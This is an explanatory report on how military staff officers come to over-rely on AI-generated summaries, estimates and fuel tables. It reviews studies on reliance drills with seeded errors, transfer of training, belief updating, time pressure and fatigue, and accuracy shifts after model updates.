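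In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American volunteers recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, and a random half had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

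Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak solvers with an AI assistant could have passed by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a pretest before anyone received help. Among the 585 who remained, the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain these scores.

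Each of these experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and payment did not depend on correct answers. They show that people try less hard, or do less well, just after losing easy help. The experiments did not test whether effort or performance would fall more or less for an officer, who has a career at stake and months of exposure to such help.

Evidence from experienced professionals is closer to his situation but weaker in design. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, was lower after they had routinely used AI. Looking for a growth that may not be there resembles looking for an error in a summary, and these doctors were doing their normal work. But the study was observational, with no random assignment to AI use, so changes in patients or workload could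 account for some or all of the drop.

Other studies in the same review found mixed effects on how people perform without AI. Bastani and colleagues found that school pupils who practised maths with unrestricted AI help did worse later without it, though the drop is less certain under statistical methods suited to a small number of classroom groups. Lira and colleagues found that people wrote better on their own after practising with AI. In a study by Vicente and colleagues, medical trainees working alone did slightly better on cases where the AI had been right, but they also repeated its systematic mistakes. That result matters most for checking, because an officer who has learned a tool's mistakes has no reason to see them as mistakes.

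### Seeded errors and reliance drills

If officers stop checking because they rarely find mistakes, trainers can plant some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* that organisations discreetly put mistakes into the AI output people use at work and see who notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. Trainers can alter an output by hand or instruct the model to give a convincing wrong answer. People who repeatedly miss the mistakes first get a warning and then, if necessary, a training course.

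Seeding errors gives an officer more to find. If trainers add 8 seeded errors to a month's 800 summaries from the tool with the 0.1% error rate, an officer who checks everything finds about 8.8 errors instead of 0.8, or roughly one in every 90 summaries. Someone will also tell him if he misses a seeded error, whereas a real error he misses may end up in a briefing without anyone noticing.

The earlier experiments suggest that the seeded errors should include both omissions and false statements, since practice with one kind of failure did not help the Berlin students with the other. The errors should probably also arrive irregularly. In the Navy experiment, people whose system missed 7 faults in every block still caught few of them, so people could get used to seeded errors that arrive at a constant rate.

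Hunter and colleagues propose drills but had not tested whether they work. The best support comes from the Berlin students who became more careful after a single wrong diagnosis, but that effect lasted two hours and does not show that drills would keep officers alert for a year.

Drills can also lead staff to overestimate how often the tool errs. The officer who finds 8.8 errors in a month may conclude that the tool errs in 1.1% of its summaries, eleven times the true rate, and start rejecting good ones. Hunter and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend a debriefing after each drill. In the debriefing, trainers should tell staff which errors they planted. Staff who feel that someone may trick them at any moment may also become anxious or switch to unmonitored AI tools from the internet.

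When drills succeed, the extra checking takes time. At 5 minutes each, 800 checks take 67 hours a month. With a real error rate of 0.1%, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error does harm equivalent to more than about 83 hours of work. Errors in routine summaries may do less harm than that, in which case a drill that persuades officers to check every summary would waste more time than the errors do. Commanders should decide where checking is worthwhile before they use seeded errors to encourage it.

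The most serious objection to planting errors in live work is that an error nobody catches could reach a commander and affect a decision. Unannounced drills during normal work give the most realistic measure of behaviour, but Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people work under time pressure, cannot reverse their decisions or have few safeguards. These conditions are common in operational staff work. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. An ordinary headquarters could reduce the danger by holding every altered summary inside the tool, so that an officer who approves it sees the correction before he can send it on.

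Drills with seeded errors help an officer less when his own judgment has weakened. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. By that definition, an officer who accepts a bad estimate is not over-reliant if he could no longer write a better one. A drill would still show that he accepted the error, but more drills might not help him. He would need to practice writing estimates without the tool, and trainers would need those estimates anyway to assess how well he works alone.

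## What carries over when the task changes

An officer who has spent months checking machine-written summaries may move on to drafting fuel tables with the same AI model. He may fail to transfer a checking rule that would work just as well on the tables, or he may transfer a belief about the model's accuracy that was true only of summaries. An exercise that simply encourages officers to apply old lessons to new work could correct the first error but reinforce the second.

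### Why a useful rule stays behind

*How People Learn* (National Research Council, 2000) describes an early theory that learning carries over when two tasks share the same facts and skills. On that theory, the officer should do well, because he checks a fuel table much as he checks a summary, by opening the source, finding the place and comparing. But he first has to notice that the two tasks are similar.

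The psychologists Gick and Holyoak demonstrated the difficulty in the early 1980s. Their participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down one road, because a large force would set off the mines. He splits the army into small groups that arrive together by different roads. The participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with a ray that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Most participants didn't think of using the general's plan, though many found the solution once the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

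Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers have disagreed about far transfer for a century partly because they were comparing different things. They describe nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for how the setting changes. Here they are applied to the officer:

| Dimension | In the course | In the new task |
|---|---|---|
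| Learned skill | steps for checking a summary | a general rule that he must fit to a table |
| Performance change | how accurately he checks | whether he checks at all |
| Memory demands | an instructor tells him to check | he has to think of it himself |
| Knowledge domain | intelligence | fuel supply |
| Physical context | classroom | command post |
| Temporal context | the same afternoon | five months later |
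| Functional context | an exercise | a real order |
| Social context | alone | colleagues waiting for the table |
| Modality | text on a screen | figures read out over a radio |

A course might succeed on some rows and fail on others, which is why Barnett and Ceci call a single effect size for far transfer misguided. They add that many of the conditions that matter most remain untested. (Stress is not one of their dimensions, and it affects checking in ways of its own.)

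Research on statistical rules suggests that training can carry over to new domains. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are a better guide than small ones. After brief laboratory sessions, people reasoned statistically more often and better. In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught the rule with examples from either sports or ability testing, then tested people on problems from both domains, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, it made no difference which domain people had trained in. After two weeks, they did better in the domain they had trained in, but the training still helped in the other.

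Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the training had a statistically significant effect but noted that most of the students still did not apply the rule to the example problems. Detterman (1993) made the broader claim that people do not regularly transfer what they learn. The 1991 results don't support a claim that strong, but a commander needs to know how many officers will use a rule, and average performance can improve even if most officers never use it.

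Training can still help after a longer gap. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes training high school students to resist causal illusions, the mistake of seeing cause and effect between unrelated things. Six months later, the researchers still found a benefit on a task with a different set-up and content from the earlier one.

### The business students and the racing team

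Daniel Kahneman, whose work made cognitive biases widely known, doubted that training people to avoid them would help outside the laboratory, where nobody reminds people to look out for bias. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this with graduate students at the business school HEC Paris. The students played an 80-to-100-minute detective game that taught them about three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. After each part, the game gave them feedback on their decisions and more practice problems.

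In a regular class, with no mention of the game, the students then decided whether a motor-racing team should enter a race. The payoffs favoured racing, and a graph of past engine failures looked inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The trained students had already played the game, while the untrained students were due to play it later. Among the 290 students who didn't know the case, 58.8% of the trained group chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained group.

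That is a drop of 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported 29%, which doesn't match its own figures, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%.

The students picked their own training sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up early, and the trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues therefore compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case, because they should be more alike. The gap was wider in this comparison (48.0% against 72.7%), but it included only 94 people. The researchers had not preregistered their analysis plan.

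The effect may also have faded. Of the students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but the later group had only 57 students. The rate of choosing to race was 15 points lower in the first group than among untrained students, and 9 points lower in the second. With so few students in the second group, its 9-point difference could easily be chance. The study is better evidence for transfer over a week or two than over seven weeks.

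A more basic problem is that withdrawing from the race was the right answer for every student. A game that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result, just as a test in which every AI output is wrong cannot distinguish people who spot errors from people who distrust all outputs. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this did not explain the effect. However, confidence is only a rough measure of caution. The trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it, and they made no more use of temperature, the decisive fact. A second version of the case, in which racing was the better choice, would have shown whether the training improved students' judgment or only made them more cautious.

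Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, raised a different objection. Of the 52 articles on debiasing they screened, 12 met their standards, and only the HEC study measured real behaviour in a setting unlike the training. They suspect that its students learned a "trick", looking for contrary evidence when they have a hypothesis to test, and remained as prone to confirmation bias in general as before. They also call the transfer marginal because it occurred in "about 19%" of students, but this misreads the figure, which is the relative drop in the share of students who chose to race.

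For reliance training, a trick might be enough. An officer has to look for the stock report that contradicts the fuel table, and remember to do so without being asked, but he doesn't have to overcome confirmation bias in every part of his life.

### Beliefs that do not reset

Beliefs about accuracy carry over to new tasks more easily, because people don't have to think of applying them. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, recruited 240 American adults online to do three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, for a total of 7,200 trials, and the order of the tasks varied across participants.

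Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate.

Participants carried part of their beliefs about the tool's accuracy from one task to the next. If one person finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's, their opening estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher (3.0 in one statistical model and 4.3 in another). Suppose one planning officer has used the tool only for summaries and puts its accuracy at 95%, while a colleague has used it only for estimates and puts it at 65%. When both move to fuel tables, their opening estimates would probably differ by about 9 to 12 points, even though neither has seen the tool produce a table.

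Experience with the previous task may not account for all of this. Some people expect a lot of any machine, so they would report high figures at the end of one task and the start of the next even if nothing carried over. In the same experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an opening belief about 8 points higher. The first model allows for stable differences between people, but with only two transitions per person it probably doesn't remove them all. Better evidence that some of the carry-over is real comes from the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task, which the researchers had set. When they left participants' closing estimates out of the model, this accuracy also predicted the next opening belief.

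Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. This is too strict for a single system, because a tool that writes poor estimates may well produce poor tables too, and a person could reasonably lower his expectations a little. The mistake is to carry over more of the earlier judgment than the similarity between the tasks justifies, and an officer usually can't tell how similar they are.

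Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate let it answer more often. The effect was modest. By the paper's estimates, believing it was 9 to 12 points more accurate would raise a 50% chance of using its answer to about 54 or 55%. Participants also chose only between doing the work themselves and handing it over, whereas an officer can accept, reject or check a table.

### How fast experience should correct a belief

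A wrong opening belief does less harm if people correct it quickly. To judge how quickly they should, Biswas and colleagues used a Beta-Bernoulli model. "Bernoulli" refers to outcomes with only two possibilities, here right and wrong, and "Beta" to the mathematical curve that describes a person's uncertainty about how often each occurs. The model updates a belief in the same way as Trattner's formula for perceived reliability. With p as the opening belief, S as the number of imagined earlier outcomes behind it, and c correct and f incorrect answers seen since, the updated belief is

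(S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

A person who starts at 70% with S = 10 behaves as if he had seen 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. One more right answer takes him to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, and a wrong one takes him to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%.

The researchers estimated S by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe if the next answer turned out right and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. Under the model, the two replies differ by 1 ÷ (S + 1). If a participant replies 73% and 64%, the gap is 9 points and S is about 10. The benchmark therefore uses the weight that each participant gave their own opening belief.

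Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the Bayesian model prescribes (0.52 of the Bayesian step in the main analysis, and 0.47 to 0.49 in the others). Suppose S is 10 for both officers with the fuel tables, and they see the same ten tables, each followed by the correct answer. Under the model, the gap between them would halve, from 9–12 points to about 5 or 6. At half the Bayesian rate, 7 to 9 points would remain. In ordinary staff work they may never learn which tables were right, and without that feedback nothing in the model closes the gap.

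In August 2026 the same researchers published a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which found that 67.3% of belief reports did not change after feedback. Among those that did, the average change was about 95% of the size Bayesian updating would produce. The overall figure of about half therefore combines many reports that didn't change with fewer that changed by roughly the right amount. The 95% is calculated only from reports that changed, so it doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners.

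A person may also have learned something without changing their report. Someone at 80% with S = 10 should raise their estimate by less than 2 points after a correct answer, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for such a small change. They may also round their answers or tire of being asked. Participants were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they had expected, which fits this explanation.

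Some people may still have failed to learn. Participants who never changed their reports got feedback that was about as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their reports were an average of 29.5 points from the assistant's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others. But this comparison also relies on the reports, so it can't rule out that these participants' beliefs changed even though their reports didn't.

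### What an exercise has to vary

None of these experiments trained people to check a language model's work across several staff tasks, so using their results to design an exercise requires inference.

Training should vary the kind of task but keep the checking rule the same. Officers could check a summary, a fuel table and a translated message in one session, then explain what the three checks had in common. Sellier and colleagues think the range of problems in their game may have helped, along with its practice, feedback and appeal, but they did not test these separately. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Aczel and colleagues in which people learned to spot analogies between situations where biases arise. Four weeks later, the people trained this way did better on four statistical biases taken together, though not on any single one. This gives some support to asking officers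 for comparisons, but it doesn't show that comparing a summary with a fuel table will make them check the table.

Reminders should vary too. If an instructor always begins by asking officers to find the errors, the officers practise checking but not remembering to check. Later sessions could place errors in an exercise about something else, such as planning a river crossing, without anyone mentioning the tool. The HEC study shows how to measure unprompted use of a lesson, but not that unprompted practice makes such use more likely, although that seems a reasonable guess given Gick and Holyoak's results.

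To make officers less likely to carry beliefs about the tool's accuracy from one task to another, training should vary the tool's error rate between tasks and show officers its record on each. Half the officers could move from a task the tool does well to one it does badly, and the other half could do the reverse, because officers who see only bad surprises may start rejecting good work. Everyone in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw all three levels of accuracy, so it can't show whether seeing such contrasts reduces carryover.

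When officers move to a new task in their real work, they could first judge a dozen or more outputs and see the correct answers. The Beta-Bernoulli model suggests that this would partly correct a wrong initial belief, though perhaps slowly. Ventura and colleagues' experiment suggests that an accuracy figure alone would probably do less.

In the final test, which uses a task left out of the exercise, trainers should give credit for catching an error by any method. For example, an officer who knows from experience that a fuel figure is impossible should get credit even if he never opened the source. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites Lave's finding that educated adults did not use the arithmetic they had learned at school to compare prices in shops, and argues that the classic definition of transfer wrongly counts many such cases as failures.

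If officers miss errors in the new task, trainers still have to find out why. *Transfer*, a review for the life sciences, distinguishes three groups of students: those who never learned the material or have forgotten it, those who don't realise it applies, and those who realise it applies but struggle to apply it. A hint can help trainers tell these groups apart. They could give officers a second set of tables and tell them to check these as they would a summary. Officers who now catch the errors already know how to check and need practice without reminders, while those who still miss them need to learn how to check a table.

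## Time pressure, fatigue and combat stress

An officer who learned to check fuel tables in a quiet classroom may have to do it at three in the morning, with a radio on and a commander waiting for the plan. The task, the tool and the right way to check are the same as in the course, but he is tired and has much less time. Fatigue and time pressure can both change how much he relies on the tool, and not always in the same direction.

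### What changes in an operations centre at night

Under a short deadline, an officer has less time for each check, and each minute spent checking does more harm because it delays the whole plan. The five-minute check that guarded against ten hours of rework was worth doing at error rates above about 0.8%. If each minute of delay now does as much harm as three minutes of lost work, the check is worth doing only above 2.5%, so an officer who skips it may be right.

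Behaviour under a deadline is hard to interpret. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who worked with a language model under a 15-minute limit, and notes that they may have accepted plausible answers quickly to manage their time. Skipped checks logged on a busy night may likewise reflect time management rather than overreliance.

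Stress also narrows attention and reduces working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use. An officer comparing a table with a stock report has to remember one figure while he looks for the other, and if he forgets it he has to start again. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests that high stress moves people from deliberate decisions towards intuitive ones. An officer who likes the tool may then accept whatever it produces, while one who finds it a nuisance may stop using it.

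### Experiments with a clock running

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed figures. In its second experiment, 316 Americans recruited online spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half the participants saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, though nothing happened if they ran over.

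| | Followed wrong or second-best advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first, no timer | 41% | 77% | 76 |
| AI advice first, timer | 59% | 74% | 41 |
| Own answer first, then AI, no timer | 36% | 79% | 79 |
| Own answer first, then AI, timer | 44% | 76% | 55 |
| No AI, no timer | – | 66% | 86 |
| No AI, timer | – | 51% | 44 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 points but lowered accuracy by only 3, compared with a 15-point drop in accuracy for people without AI. Relying on the AI more was therefore a fairly good way to cope with the time pressure. At these speeds, a person who saw the advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the timer and 29 with it. The accuracy score gives half marks for a second-best medicine, so that person would earn about 12 marks and lose about 4 without the timer, and earn about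 22 and lose about 8 with it. A staff might accept more errors in exchange for more output on routine requests, but not on convoy routes.

Stephen Rice and his colleagues found earlier that time pressure can improve people's decisions. In an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009), summarised in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they complied more and did as well as the aid or better. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) then varied the aid's reliability in a simulated search for targets from a drone. Time pressure made people depend more on the aid, which helped when it was reliable and hurt when it wasn't. In signal detection terms, time pressure seems to lower people's criterion for accepting advice, so they accept more advice,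 both right and wrong.

Time pressure can also make people rely less on advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has. People in a hurry stop adjusting early, so they keep the AI's answer if they saw it first and their own if they had already formed one. The results in the table don't fully fit this explanation, because people who answered first also followed slightly more bad advice when timed. But the timer shortened both their first decision and their reconsideration, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

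The result was different again in a study of military participants. In *The impact of time constraints on moral decision making*, they played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. The AI made them more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but the shorter time limit did not increase this effect. Some of those recommendations were obviously wrong, and people may need very little time to reject them, while a plausible error in a fuel table takes longer to find.

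In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure raised the weight that 28 participants gave the advice from 0.48 to 0.54. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Someone whose own estimate differed from the AI's by 20 points would therefore move about one point further toward the AI's estimate. The measure combines good and bad advice, so the increase could have helped or harmed accuracy.

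Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied missile-strike planning, the task closest to staff work, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They recorded how often planners used the automation as deadlines tightened, which measures use of the tool but not acceptance of its mistakes.

### Tired people may check more

Fatigue usually comes with other kinds of stress. In *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997) tested 68 US Navy SEAL trainees during "Hell Week", when they train around the clock with very little sleep. Before that week, the trainees detected 90% of the targets in a visual test. After about 73 hours, they detected 53%, and their false alarms had risen by 181%. This combination suggests that they had become worse at telling targets from non-targets, and not just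 more or less cautious about responding. Some of the apparent decline may reflect slower responses, because the test counted any response that took longer than two seconds as a false alarm. On a working-memory test, correct answers fell by 16% and reaction times rose by 42%.

About three-quarters of these trainees had taken caffeine an hour or so earlier, and 200 or 300 mg measurably improved performance on the visual test, so the loss would probably have been greater without it. But Hell Week involves far more physical hardship than a night in a headquarters. A U.S. Department of Defense paper on fatigue reports that decision errors rose by 86% after a three-day field exercise, and that soldiers' ability to identify and shoot the enemy fell by 220%. No ability can fall by more than 100%, so planners would need to check both numbers against the original data before using them.

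None of this measured reliance. The Berlin group that ran the life-support experiments did measure it, with 32 engineering students who used the diagnostic aid once by day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night, the students opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which was a day session for half the students and a night session for the rest. Seven of the 16 students in the day session followed it, compared with one of the 16 in the night session.

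The researchers think that people who know they are tired take more care to compensate. Compensating took the students more effort and slowed their responses on a side task. They also had a light workload, a warning that the aid could be wrong and no deadline that discouraged checking. A staff that is both tired and rushed may not be able to compensate this way, and neither this experiment nor the timed ones tested fatigue and time pressure together.

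More care also may not help with every kind of error. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making* reports a Washington State University experiment in which sleep loss stopped people from using feedback effectively, however much they wanted to choose well. If that carries over, a tired officer could find two errors in a row in the tool's summaries and still not start checking the rest. *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* reports that sleep-deprived people perform unevenly, with unpredictable lapses. A short test might fall between an officer's lapses, so trainers need more seeded errors at night than by day to measure how well he checks.

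### Practising under stress

Overlearning may protect a skill under stress as well as slow its decay. Automatic actions take little attention or working memory, so a person can still perform them when both are limited. The argument is strongest for physical skills. Deciding whether an estimate follows from conflicting reports will probably never become automatic, but opening the source, finding the passage and putting the two figures side by side can. An officer who does these steps without thinking has more attention left for the decision. The practice material has to contain enough errors, or the officer will overlearn clicking "accept".

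Stress exposure training goes further by making stress part of the course. It has three phases:

1. Trainees learn what stress does to people and to the task. Officers could see their own acceptance rates for wrong outputs with and without a clock.
2. They learn and practise skills for coping, such as slowing their breathing or deciding in advance what to drop, along with the task itself, in calm conditions.
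3. They practise under stressors that increase gradually. A staff might start with an hour for a batch of outputs, then have half an hour, then half an hour with radio traffic, and finally do it at night.

No course can reproduce every stress an officer will meet, so its value depends on transfer. Driskell, Johnston and Salas, in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (2001), tested people on a laboratory task under stress before training, again after it, and then with either a stressor or a task that the training hadn't covered. The benefits of training remained in both cases. This is encouraging, but each test changed only the stressor or the task, and an officer on an operation may face a new stressor and a new task at once.

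The benefits can also extend beyond the laboratory. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* (2011), 30 people with no flying experience were randomly assigned to learn to fly in a simulator with or without stress training. Those with stress training then flew better in a real aircraft. Johnston and Patton, in *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, studied US Army squads over three days and found that the soldiers' moods recovered after the stressful scenarios and that their attitudes to their teams stayed positive. Soldiers who feel better may not check advice any better, however, and none of these studies tested whether stress training stops people from accepting wrong advice.

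Practice under pressure may also have a lasting drawback. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they kept up the faster pace in blocks without it. The researchers suggest that people learn a quick way of doing the task and keep using it even if it lowers accuracy. Officers who always train in a hurry might keep rushing even when they have a whole afternoon. Trainers could end each course with an untimed session and check whether officers use the extra time.

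Trainers also need to test behaviour under time pressure. In the same experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people's behaviour in a first block with a timer predicted which of them would over-rely more in the other three blocks. Behaviour in a first block without a timer did not, though that comparison included only 41 people. An officer's score on an untimed test may therefore be a poor guide to how he will behave when he is short of time.

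### A time budget for checking

Even a perfectly trained staff can't check everything when time is short. At six minutes a check, one officer can do 40 checks in four hours but only 10 in one hour. If his course taught him how to check but not which checks to drop, he has to improvise that choice when he is least able to make it well.

Suppose he has 40 outputs to handle and a full check catches any error. The harm column is in arbitrary units, with a wrong fuel table counted as four times as harmful as a wrong estimate or summary.

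| Output | Number | Chance of error | Harm if missed | Harm prevented per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 8 | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Fuel tables | 12 | 5% | 4 | 0.20 |
| Summaries | 20 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

Without any checks, the expected harm is 3.8 units. With four hours he prevents all of it. With one hour, the result depends on how he spends his 10 checks:

- picking outputs at random prevents 0.95 units, or 25%
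- starting with the most error-prone outputs (8 estimates, then 2 tables) prevents 1.6 units, or 42%
- starting with the highest harm per check (10 tables) prevents 2.0 units, or 53%.

He can do better still with a shorter check that compares only a table's total with the stock report, which might take two minutes and catch 60% of errors. Checking all 12 tables this way takes 24 minutes and leaves time for full checks of 6 estimates. Together these checks prevent 2.34 units, or 62%. Courses could therefore teach a quick and a full version of each check, and measure how much each one catches.

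The order of work may matter for the few outputs that get a full check. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, the half of participants most prone to follow bad advice were 55% accurate on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came first, and 70% accurate when they had to answer before seeing it. An officer with that tendency could write down his own rough estimate before reading the tool's, but this takes longer, so he could do fewer checks.

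Fatigue further reduces the number of checks an officer can do. The SEAL trainees took 63% longer to complete a test of learning sequences after about 73 hours of Hell Week. If an officer's checks slowed as much, each would take nearly 10 minutes and he would finish only 6 in the hour. Trainers should measure how long checks take at night before they decide how many a night shift can do.

An officer who drops a check can also label the output unchecked, so that the commander knows which parts of the plan rest on the tool alone. In exercises, trainers can give a staff the same mixed batch with less and less time, and score the harm it prevents instead of the number of errors it finds. That rewards an officer for not checking the summaries, which is the right choice only while the error rates in his table are accurate. If the summaries' error rate rose to 10%, their expected harm would be 2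 units, and he would still check none of them.

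## How a model update changes where a system errs

Officers decide what to check using error rates that apply to one version of a model. When the supplier replaces that version, the new one can make fewer errors overall but more in the work that officers have learned not to check. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. She doesn't know that its replacement, which is 98% accurate, errs on elderly patients.

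### More accurate, but worse for the staff

Suppose an update changes the monthly errors of the planning staff's tool as follows, while the officers still check only the estimates and catch every error in them.

| | Number | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (unchecked) | 800 | 8 (1%) | 32 (4%) |
| Estimates (checked) | 200 | 40 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 36 (3.6%) |

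Accuracy rises from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the supplier can truthfully advertise a quarter fewer errors. But the staff now miss 32 errors a month instead of 8, and their over-reliance rises from 17% to 89%.

Telling the officers about the change would help less than one might expect. If they moved their 200 checks to the summaries, they would catch about 8 of the 32 errors there. They would miss the other 24 and the 4 in the estimates, for a total of 28. The old model made most of its errors in a fifth of the work, so a few checks caught most of them. The new model's errors are more spread out, so even if retraining taught officers where the errors are now, they would need 700 checks a month to get back to 8 missed errors.

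### Why a better model makes new mistakes

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its settings to reduce its average error over many examples. Many different settings give about the same average error but lead to different mistakes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would make 5.2% of the answers newly wrong and another 5.2% newly right.

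A large improvement doesn't remove the problem. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images still went from right to wrong. These are negative flips, and items that go from wrong to right are positive flips. As shares of all items,

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

In the planning example, the 1.2-point gain could come from fixing errors in 36 estimates (3.6%) and introducing errors in 24 summaries (2.4%). Fixing 12 estimates and introducing no errors would give the same gain, so the accuracy figures alone can't show which happened.

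### Measuring compatibility

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right:

- all-item rate = negative flips ÷ all items
- old-correct rate = negative flips ÷ items the old model got right

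The 24 broken summaries are 2.4% of all 1,000 summaries and 2.5% of the 952 that the old model got right. The two rates are close because the old model was nearly always right. If a model had been right on only 40% of items and 10% of all items went from right to wrong, the second rate would be 25%.

Bansal and colleagues measure the same thing from the other side. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

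compatibility = items both models got right ÷ items the old model got right

The new model is either right or wrong on each of those items, so compatibility is 1 minus the old-correct rate. In the example it is 928 ÷ 952, or 97.5%. (Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the new model's errors are new ones. By their formula, it is 0 only if the new model fails on everything that the old one got right.)

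The update scored 97.5% even though it quadrupled the errors the staff missed, because the score counts all right answers equally and every answer it broke was in the unchecked summaries. The old model erred on so few summaries that breaking 3% of the correct ones multiplied the errors by four. Bansal and colleagues also define a "locally compatible" update, which must stay right wherever the old model was right and the user trusted it. This definition suits the staff better, since a newly wrong estimate does little harm if it is checked, but the supplier would have to know which outputs the officers skip.

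### How often answers flip

Studies of earlier language models found that even trivial changes turned some right answers wrong. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, a model then widely used to classify text, changing only the random seed. Across seven tasks, an average of 4.3% of items went from right to wrong. When they moved to a larger BERT on one of these tasks, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of items went from right to wrong, eight times the gain.

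In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied language models adapted to particular tasks. From Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy at choosing a sensible ending to a passage barely changed (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of all items flipped. When the same models summarised dialogues, the average score rose slightly after the update, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Any drop in word overlap with a human-written summary counted as a lower score, so many of those summaries were probably just worded differently. For staff work, someone would have to check whether each changed summary had become wrong.

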